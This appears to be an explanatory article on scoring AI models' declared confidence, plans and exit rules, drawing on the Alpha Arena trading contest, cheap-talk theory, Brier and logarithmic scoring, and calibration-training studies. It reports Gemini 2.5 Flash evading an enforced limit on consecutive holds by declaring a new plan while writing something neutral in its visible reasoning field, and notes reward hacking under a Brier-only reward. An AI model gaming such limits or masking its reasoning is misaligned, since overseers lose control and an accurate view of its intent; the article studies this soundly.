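# Scoring the plans, horizons and confidence levels that AI models declare

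## What models declare, and when a declaration costs nothing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of their work as agents, writing software, searching the web or trading for hours without a person checking each step. Before the work starts, the people who build and test them often ask a model to state how sure it is of an answer, how long a job will take, which steps it intends to follow, or what it will refrain from doing. A declaration is any such advance statement by a model about its own answer, conduct or results.

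People rely on what models declare. A user who reads "95% sure" may not check the answer, and a manager who approves a plan expects to get roughly that plan. But usually nothing happens to a model that declares one thing and does another, so it is unclear how much its declarations are worth. It is also unclear whether evaluators should attach consequences to all of them. Both questions depend a lot on the kind of declaration, as a single trade shows.

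### A bitcoin trade with a plan attached

In October 2025 the AI research lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies with no human intervention. The entrants in the contest, called Alpha Arena, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1. They traded perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts are bets that a price will rise or fall, usually with leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. Every two or three minutes Nof1's software sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account, and the model returned an action: buy, sell short, hold or close. A model that opened a position also had to supply a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan.

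Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one of these records. On 19 October Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with twentyfold leverage, a position worth about $67,000, and declared the following:

| Field | What Claude declared | What held Claude to it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit target | $111,000 | An order that closed the trade automatically |
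| Stop-loss | $106,361 | An order of the same kind |
| Voiding condition | The four-hour RSI falls back below 40 | Claude's own next decision |
| Money at risk | $997 | Nothing directly; it follows from the stop and the position size |
| Confidence | 0.72 | Nothing, beyond an instruction to size positions by it |

(The RSI, or relative strength index, gauges recent price momentum on a scale from 0 to 100.)

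Bitcoin crossed $111,000 a little under sixteen hours later and the order closed the trade. Claude had looked at fresh data 443 times by then and held every time. Nof1 presents this as Claude sticking to its exit plan, and in one respect it did, since it held at the last check when it could have taken a profit of more than $1,700. But the four-hour RSI was 45.4 when Claude bought, then 49.4, 51.7, 49.9 and 58.7. It never fell below 40, so Claude never had to decide whether to follow the RSI condition, the only part of the plan that nothing enforced.

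Even within this one account, the exchange may not have enforced every declared stop and target. Claude also held XRP, another cryptocurrency, with a declared stop and target. The bitcoin entry lists two exchange order numbers, but the XRP entry lists −1 in both places. This suggests no orders were in place for XRP, in which case its stop was as voluntary as the RSI rule.

### Forecasts, plans and promises

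The record contains several kinds of statement that fail in different ways, and asking only whether Claude did what it said it would do hides those differences.

The claim that bitcoin will reach $111,000 before it falls to $106,361 is a forecast about the world. Claude's trade was far too small to move the bitcoin price, so whether the forecast is correct doesn't depend on what Claude does next.

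The $997 at risk is closer to a forecast Claude makes about its own result. An outcome can score it, but Claude can affect that outcome by closing the trade early. The figure was slightly too low, because a fall to the stop would have cost 0.62 × $1,665, or $1,032 before fees. Most of the gap arose because Claude paid a little more than the price it had seen when it calculated the figure.

The RSI condition is a plan, a step that Claude intends to take if something happens. Claude can carry out a plan, drop it, or amend it by announcing a change, with a reason, before the original falls due, but a plan isn't true or false in the way a forecast is.

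Nothing in the record is a promise, because a promise has to be made to someone. Suppose Claude had been managing a client's savings and had told the client it would sell all the bitcoin if the RSI fell below 40, and the client had relied on that instead of arranging other protection. The words would be the same, but Claude could no longer change its mind unless the client agreed.

If the RSI had dropped to 38, Claude had held on anyway, and bitcoin had then risen to $111,000, the forecast would have come true but Claude would have broken its plan. Any client would have made money but could still complain about the broken plan. If the price had instead fallen straight to the stop, the forecast would have failed even though Claude followed the plan exactly. A single score for "consistency" would not show whether the forecast came true or whether Claude followed its plan.

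Alpha Arena's first season made the distinctions harder to see because a model could not change a position's size or exit levels after opening it. It could only hold or close. Nof1 reports that in trial runs before the launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed early more often than the other models. This could be indiscipline, or a series of sensible changes of mind that the model could act on only by closing. Nof1 gives no rate for these early exits and says it is still investigating them.

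Sometimes a model couldn't work out what its own plan was, so it neither kept nor dropped it. GPT-5 wrote "EMA20 reclaim" into one plan (the EMA20 is a moving average of recent prices) and later questioned how to apply the phrase. A small version of Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.7 and set a 0.5% profit target at 4,477.47, which is a gain of only 0.3%. It noticed the discrepancy, hesitated, and held instead of selling. Much of this confusion probably came from the setup, which showed each model its open positions and exit plans but not the history of its earlier states and actions. Nof1 acknowledges that more context might fix some of this, but suspects that models also have a deeper difficulty staying coherent over time.

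### A 72% chance of what?

An evaluator must specify which event a confidence score refers to before scoring it, even though it looks like the easiest declaration to score. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator can see what happened afterwards.

Suppose Claude meant that the price would hit the target before the stop. Per bitcoin, winning brings 111,000 − 108,026 = 2,974 dollars and losing costs 108,026 − 106,361 = 1,665. Before fees, the trade breaks even at the probability p for which

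p × 2,974 = (1 − p) × 1,665, so p = 1,665 / 4,639 ≈ 0.36.

So the stop and target already imply a minimum confidence level. Anyone who places this trade to make money, and plans to hold it until the price reaches one of the two levels, must think the chance of success is above 36%. Someone with no idea where bitcoin is heading could reasonably guess 36% too, because in a fair game the chance of reaching the upper level first is the distance from the entry price to the lower level divided by the distance between the two levels.

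Read this way, 0.72 is a very bold number. It implies an expected profit of about $1,040, a tenth of the whole account, from one trade. For comparison, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, worked out break-even rates for four trading agents run by their own company, Hygentra, using average wins and losses after fees. Three of the agents won within three percentage points of their break-even rate, and the best beat it by nine. Claude would be declaring a margin of 36 points. (The fee that they assume, 0.09% for a purchase and sale together, would lift Claude's break-even chance to about 38% and leave the comparison much as it is.)

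Claude's 0.72 may have been the probability of something easier, such as the trade closing at any profit. Claude partly controls whether that happens, since it can close the position as soon as it is a few dollars up. The number may instead have been the probability that bitcoin would rise, but then it needs a horizon, a stated period for the forecast to cover, and the record has none. Or it may have been a grade for the quality of the opportunity, in which case it can't be scored against any outcome. Nof1's instructions suggest this last reading, because they tied position size to both the model's "inherent conviction" and its confidence score.

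The final check before the exit gives another reason to doubt that 0.72 was an up-to-date forecast of reaching the target. Bitcoin was at $110,857.50, $142.50 short of the target, and the fair-game chance of reaching it first had risen to about 97%, but Claude returned 0.72 again. Nof1's software had listed the original score in the account summary, and Claude most likely copied it.

Nof1 observed that Qwen 3 routinely declared the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that this ordering was stable across runs but appeared unrelated to how well the models traded. In the season's final standings, however, the most confident model finished first and the least confident finished last. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, reports a gain of 22.3% for Qwen3-Max and a loss of 62.7% for GPT-5.

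Neither observation should carry much weight. The season lasted 17 days, and Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* recorded DeepSeek in the lead with a 46% gain, which had shrunk to about 5% by the end. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About one random run in ten did as well as the best model at its late-October peak, and the final results looked no better than chance. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that even a single run lasting a year was not enough to tell most models apart. If the profits are mostly noise, whether a model's declared confidence matches them means little. Nof1 itself calls these early findings and lists small samples among the season's flaws.

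Individual trades would make a better test than season totals. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives win rates of between 25% and 30% for all six models. Claude's account shows scores of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.62 on its three open positions. If those scores are typical, and if they meant "this trade will make money", Claude was overconfident by about 40 points. A model with a low win rate can still make money if its wins are large enough, as Qwen3-Max showed.

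### Cheap talk

Economists call statements like the RSI condition "cheap talk", meaning communication that costs nothing to send and does not restrict what the sender does next. Cheap talk is not necessarily worthless, and the theory is about when a listener can learn something from it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis of how much a sender can credibly tell a receiver whose interests differ from its own. In its simplest example, the sender knows a number t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver must choose an action without knowing t. The receiver wants the action to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge. If the receiver took every report literally, the sender would add b to each one, and the receiver would learn to discount it. The paper proves that exact reporting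 breaks down whenever b is above zero, though the sender can still credibly give a vague report if b is small enough. With b = 0.1, the sender can credibly convey only whether t is above or below 0.3. Once b reaches 0.25, the receiver learns nothing from the report.

A model may gain from sounding sure, for example because users prefer confident answers. If the result carries over to such a model, its stated confidence may still distinguish "fairly sure" from "doubtful", but the listener has no reason to trust the second decimal of 0.72.

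*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes conditions under which statements that carry no direct penalty deserve belief. One is that the statement is self-committing, meaning that if the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what it said. For example, if two friends want to meet and one says "I'll be at the station at six", the other will go there, which gives the first a reason to go too. Claude's voiding condition isn't self-committing, because no one acts differently in response to it. If the RSI falls to 39, Claude has the same reasons for closing or holding as it would have had without the declaration.

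One objection to using this theory is that it assumes a sender with interests of its own, and Claude may have had no interest in inflating its confidence. Even then, there would be nothing to keep its stated confidence accurate.

Evidence from a much larger deployment suggests simply making agents declare a danger does little to restrain them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their own lab operates. The second fleet consisted mostly of paper accounts trading at live prices. The strongest prompt they found there told agents to compute and state, before each purchase, how far the price could move before the exchange would liquidate the position (close it by force because losses had used up the collateral). Agents stated the distance in 45% of their entries but chose the same position sizes anyway.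 Position size followed a risk setting the user had chosen beforehand. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. Stating the risk probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think it was a sign that the agent was already set on an aggressive trade.

### Execution, penalty and record

Binding means attaching a consequence to a declaration, and there are three ways of doing it.

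Execution, in which software carries out the declaration, is the most direct, as when the exchange order carried out Claude's target. It can work well. Barton and colleagues compared their agents' actual exits with an automatic rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule was better by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the sixteen exit rules they tried, including this one, made the fleet profitable.

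An agent's good behaviour is also easy to misread when an engine executes what the agent declares. Naja and colleagues report that 97.5% of their agents' losses, over 2,627 mostly simulated positions, fell within the stops the agents had declared, and they describe this as discipline. But the trading engine executed the stops, so the figure is useful evidence that the engine worked and very little evidence of what the models would have done on their own. In August 2026 a configuration change switched off stop execution for thirteen days, and the models could not have switched it back on, however disciplined they were. One run also declared a limit of five simultaneous positions but reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days, so the engine evidently did not block it. That run belonged to the most profitable of the four agents. The least profitable agent kept nearly 96% of its losses within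 its stops and would have lost money even if every stop had held.

When software enforces a rule, a model can obey the wording and still evade the purpose. Nof1 tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in a version of its setup that allowed no more than three holds in a row. The model also had an action for setting a trading plan and a one-line field for its thinking. Its internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued a new trading plan, wrote something neutral in the visible field, and resumed holding. This is one case with one small model, but it should worry anyone who hopes to fix the problem by requiring more declarations, because the model evaded the limit by declaring a plan.

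A looser way to hold a model to its declarations is to keep a public log of what it declared and what it did, and leave the consequences to whoever reads it. Alpha Arena did this fairly thoroughly. Outsiders can verify the first season's trades on the exchange, and according to Sina, Nof1 archived every prompt, chain of reasoning and order from a second round, Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to early December 2025. But a log can only expose breaches of terms that somebody wrote down. Naja and colleagues could date the position-limit breach in their data to the day, but the data had no field for a maximum holding time, so they couldn't calculate how often an agent exceeded one.

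The remaining option is a penalty, which takes away points, money or a place in the next round after a breach. Penalties work on people partly because people expect them, and some people even set fines for themselves to break a habit. A language model can also respond to a penalty it expects, either because the operator mentions it in the prompt or because the model guesses. The developer can train the model on the penalised score, which makes the conduct that loses points rarer. Or someone can use the scores to decide which model to run next. This changes which models stay in use, but not the models themselves. An evaluator who does none of this and only deducts points afterwards has taken a measurement, which may be useful but won't make the model's next declaration more reliable.

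Telling the model doesn't guarantee a response, either. In one of the four modes of Season 1.5, the models could see their rivals' balances and rankings as they traded. Grok 4.20 did best in that mode, gaining 34.6% from 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt. Sina notes that the experiment can't show whether Grok traded so little because it saw the rankings or because market conditions favored it. Across all four modes, only 6 of the 32 accounts made money. Nof1 plans a longer run and more controls for Season 2, which had not begun by late November 2026.

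Nof1 did not score the confidence field in the first season. To do so, it would have had to decide which event the 0.72 referred to and then choose a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it really believes.

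## Scoring a declared confidence level

Suppose Nof1 had decided that Claude's 0.72 meant the chance of bitcoin reaching the target before the stop. The usual way to score it would be the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Bitcoin did reach the target, so Claude would have scored (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. A trader who had declared the fair-game chance of 36% would have scored 0.41.

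Claude's better score is no evidence that 0.72 was the better estimate, because when an event happens, whoever gave it the higher probability always scores better. The Brier score is useful because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

### Proper and improper rules

Let p be the probability that a model really assigns to its answer being right, and q the probability it reports. A scoring rule S gives a loss S(q, 1) if the answer is right and S(q, 0) if it is wrong. A model that reports q therefore expects to lose

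L(q) = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a lower expected loss than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. For the Brier score,

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

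If a model is right 70% of the time and its own estimate is also 70%, reporting 0.70 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.95 raises the expected loss to about 0.27, because overstating the probability by 0.25 adds the square of that amount, about 0.06.

Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. The same model's expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. Its expected loss is 0.42 if it honestly reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1.0. The rule would therefore reward models for reporting certainty whenever their confidence is above 50%.

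The logarithmic rule is the other common choice. For a declared confidence q, the loss is −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. This rule is also strictly proper. The 70% model has an expected loss of 0.61 if it reports 0.70 and 0.93 if it reports 0.95. In practice, the two rules differ mainly at the extremes. A model that declares 100% and is wrong has a loss of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite loss under the logarithmic rule.

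There are infinitely many other proper rules. Savage described in 1971 how to generate them from curves, and Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory in 2007 to forecasts of many other kinds. For a loss, start with any curve over p that bends downwards, such as p(1 − p), and draw the tangent at the reported q. The height of that tangent above the true p is the expected loss. The curve lies below all its tangents and touches each at one point, so the forecaster loses least by choosing the tangent at p itself. (Declared durations and costs need related rules, such as interval scores.)

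Even a strictly proper rule gives only a weak reason to be precise. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.72 instead of 0.70 adds only 0.0004 to its expected Brier loss. Exaggeration also takes many outcomes to detect, because a report of 0.95 scores better than 0.70 whenever the model is right. If the questions are independent, the expected gap between those two reports reaches twice its standard error only after about 54 questions. Each of Alpha Arena's models would have needed dozens of scored trades before its confidence scores were very informative.

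### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't score confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Such grading is technically proper, because an honest confidence report scores at least as well as any other. It isn't strictly proper, because every other report scores just as well. A model can attach "99% sure" to everything without lowering its score, so the grading gives it no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

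The grading is worse for the decision whether to answer at all, because it favours guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns none, so even a very poor guess is worth making. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has one chance in 365 of being right. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The incentive to guess would produce this behaviour, but the example doesn't prove that it did. Kalai and his co-authors also argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, makes some false statements likely whatever the grading.

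Grading by plain accuracy can also rank the less reliable of two models higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

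### An announced threshold

Their remedy is to print the stakes in the question. The evaluator picks a threshold t and tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The 2025 paper has a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip.) Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and a threshold of 0 brings back ordinary grading.

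Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the evaluator should announce the penalty. Without that information, a model has no basis for setting how confident it should be before answering, and the test partly measures how well its usual readiness to guess happens to suit the penalty.

The 2026 article tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often as the announced threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

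The same experiment shows that the choice of score can determine whether a developer sees a change as an improvement. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost one point. When the prompt announced the scoring, double-checking helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two.

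An announced threshold t reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below t. If one user wants to double-check answers below 60% and another wants to double-check those below 95%, they would have to run the test twice, and users rarely state a threshold at all.

### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on announced thresholds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Each maths problem came with a random threshold t in the prompt. The model didn't learn to use it. It abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the value of t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where it should always have answered.

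In their next method, the model gives an answer and a confidence q. Software then submits the answer if q is at least a threshold t and abstains otherwise. The model never receives t, and its reward is the average over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, so Wu and colleagues rescale the scores before averaging them. They multiply every score by 2(1 − t) and add 2t − 1, which makes a correct answer worth 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The rescaling doesn't change the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile.

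Now suppose the model declares q and is right. The thresholds below q contribute 1 each, which adds up to q. The thresholds above q contribute 2t − 1 each, which adds up to q − q². The total is 2q − q². If the model is wrong, the thresholds below q contribute −q instead, and the total is −q². Both cases fit a single formula, with v equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = v − (q − v)².

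This equals one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. The Brier score is therefore closely related to the threshold test, and measures how well a stated confidence would serve people whose thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Weighting the thresholds differently gives a different scoring rule. Putting most of the weight near 0 and 1 gives something close to the logarithmic rule, which Wu and colleagues also tried. Schervish showed in 1989 that proper rules for yes-or-no events can in general be written as weighted averages over thresholds, so an evaluator who picks a rule also decides which thresholds matter most. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, which poorly suits a hospital that would act on a model's answer only when the declared confidence is above 99%.

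### Calibration and discrimination

A proper score rewards a model for declaring its actual confidence, even when that confidence is poorly informed. A model can be perfectly calibrated by declaring its overall success rate every time, without distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones.

Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score separates this kind of success from a more useful kind. Group the answers by declared confidence. In group k, let qₖ be the declared confidence, oₖ the share of answers that were right and wₖ the group's share of all answers. Let o be the share right overall. Then

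Brier score = Σ wₖ(qₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is miscalibration, the gap between the model's declared confidence and what happened. The second is discrimination, which is large if the model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. The remaining term is the score a forecaster would get by always declaring the base rate o.

Here are three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

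| What the model declares | Answers right | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half, 50% on the rest | 45 of 50, then 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 100% on half, 80% on the rest | 45 of 50, then 25 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The overconfident model in the bottom row has the worst Brier score, but I would be wrong to discard it on that basis alone.

 

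Anyone who has seen the overconfident model's record can read its "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%, which gives them the same information as the middle model. Relabelling can't help with the model that always declares 70%, because it declares the same confidence for every answer and so gives readers no way to tell which ones to check.

Studies of language models usually report two figures. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by declared confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. The AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher declared confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The model that always declares 70% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the other two have 0.74.

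### Training models on the score

Several groups have trained models on the Brier score itself.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the reward v − (q − v)², the same formula that averaging thresholds gives. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. An honest model with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from many questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. A second set of runs used maths problems.

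Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths with the same reward, then tested it on competition problems and on SimpleQA. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not use reinforcement learning. It computes the average Brier score across the confidence levels the model could write, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and adjusts the model to lower that average. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four GPUs.

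| Study and training data | Compared with | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks | Accuracy, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Training on correctness alone | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 63.0% → 62.1% | 53.9% → 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Training on correctness alone | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 72.9% → 72.7% | 52.5% → 50.9% |
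| Wu and colleagues, maths | Original model | 0.33 → 0.03 | 0.82 → 0.46 | 59.0% → 75.5% | 6.2% → 5.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 8B, HotpotQA | Original model | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 36.2% → 33.2% | 65.6% → 63.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen 7B, HotpotQA | Original model | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 29.0% → 28.6% | 63.7% → 63.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral 8B, HotpotQA | Original model | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 31.6% → 30.4% | 59.5% → 59.1% |

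(The trained-task figures for Wu and colleagues are for the AIME 2024 competition, and their calibration error is a smoothed version of the usual one. The new-task figures for the other two studies are averages over four to six datasets.)

Calibration improved in every row, usually by a lot on the trained task and by less on new ones. Accuracy mostly did not fall. The rise from 59.0% to 75.5% came largely from practising maths, since training the same model on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 70.5%. Some individual losses were larger than the averages for Li and colleagues show. The worst was a drop of almost six points for Ministral on StrategyQA, a set of questions with unstated reasoning steps.

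The HotpotQA result in the top row is less impressive once it is split into calibration and discrimination. After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.37, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model would get the same figures by writing "100%" after every answer. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21, but always declaring 62% would have scored about 0.235, which is more than four-fifths of the improvement. The rest came from better discrimination, as the AUROC rose to 0.69 and was 0.68 on the new tasks.

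Prompting for more reflection reduced calibration error much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without any written analysis.

The gains that carried over to new tasks still left large errors. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues' model was right 6% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.34. Declaring 6% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.055, although that rate wasn't available to the model in advance. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 partly supports this, because it shows that the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that confidence was still far too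 high overall.

Transfer also depends on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school maths, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.04 when they trained it on HotpotQA itself. One model can also state confidence levels for another model's answers. Their trained Llama gave better-calibrated confidence levels for GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o did, with an average error of 0.10 against 0.16.

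The way a reward combines correctness with confidence can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of reward formulas on three small models. With the Brier score as the only reward, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on easy maths problems fell from 95% to almost zero, because a model can earn a perfect score by answering wrongly and declaring 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness fixed this, provided the Brier term had no more weight than the correctness term. With equal weights, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. With double weight on the Brier term, accuracy barely changed on one maths dataset but fell to nearly zero on a harder one. The logarithmic rule is riskier still, because its penalties are unlimited and can outweigh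 any fixed reward for a correct answer unless the developer caps them.

Tan and colleagues also built strictly proper rules that punish overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In theory, all of them lead to the same honest report. In practice, the trained models mostly erred in whichever direction was penalized less, so training had not fully reached the optimum. A developer who worries more about overconfidence could therefore choose a rule that punishes it more heavily. The main comparison tests each model on the kind of question it trained on, so it doesn't show whether the same bias would appear on other kinds.

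All the models in these experiments are small (about eight billion parameters or fewer). Strictly speaking, they learn to predict the grader's verdict. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact match with a reference text, so a model that predicted the grader would reject a correct but differently worded answer would be right to declare a low number. A user who took that number as the chance that the answer is true would be slightly misinterpreting it.

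The models also did little with the confidence levels they declared. In Wu and colleagues' successful method, software compared the declared confidence with the threshold and withheld the answer if the confidence was too low. Their earlier attempt left that decision to the model, which largely ignored the threshold.

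## Whether models act on the confidence they declare

A model that declares 95% confidence and then refuses to give its answer is clearly not acting on that confidence. When a model's behaviour does match its declared confidence, it is harder to tell what the number measures. It might track the chance that the answer is right, or how ready the model is to stand by the answer. The two go together in a careful expert, but not in a bluffer, who stands by wrong answers as readily as right ones.

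### Predicting the answer and predicting the decision

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separates the confidence rating from the decision to answer, using a design adapted from experiments on animals. The model first answers a question. In a second call, it sees the question and its own answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, either on a ten-step labelled scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. It isn't told until a third call that it can either give the answer to a user or abstain. That last prompt doesn't include the rating, so the model can't refer to it.

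For comparison, Kumaran also extracted the token probability the model gave its chosen option while answering, and used separate questions to rescale it to match the model's accuracy. Models don't declare this probability, and it isn't available for many commercial models.

Each measure of confidence then has two things to predict. One AUROC shows how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and another shows how well it separates answers the model later commits to from answers it withholds. Kumaran defines

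gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

In the first tests, four models answered questions from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions with ten options each. The models did not reason before answering.

| Questions | Model | Gap, labelled scale | Gap, 0–100 scale | Gap, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
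| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Gemma 4 on SimpleQA is the starkest case. Its labelled confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53) but separated committed answers from withheld ones quite well (0.80). Its token probability predicted correctness (0.66) and whether the model committed to an answer (0.62) about equally well.

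The standard prompt for the third call included a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gaps remained. They also appeared in models that reason before answering, in 15 of 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median gap of +0.16. Token probabilities are a poor substitute for verbal confidence in those models. Where Kumaran had both measures, verbal confidence identified right answers better in four of seven pairs.

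### A calibrated model can have a gap too

A gap doesn't show that a model is bluffing. The imaginary model described earlier declared 90% on half its questions and 50% on the rest, and was right exactly that often. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.74. If it commits to every answer at 90% and withholds every answer at 50%, its AUROC for the decision is 1, so the gap is 0.26. That equals the largest gap in the table, even though the imaginary model is perfectly calibrated and acts perfectly on its confidence.

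Kumaran recognises this problem and adds a further test. For each model and dataset, he fits a straight line predicting verbal confidence from token probability and keeps only the residual, the part the line doesn't predict. He argues that if verbal confidence were just a noisier reading of the same evidence, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision. For the labelled scale, the residual predicted the decision in all eight model-dataset pairs, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

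The argument works only for noise that affects the rating alone. Suppose a model overrates answers that contain familiar names. The same mistake would raise its rating and make it more willing to commit, so the leftover confidence would predict the decision even if the rating were simply the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The test therefore can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that also drives the decision. For a user the difference hardly matters, since in both cases this part of the confidence helps to predict what the model will do but not whether it is right.

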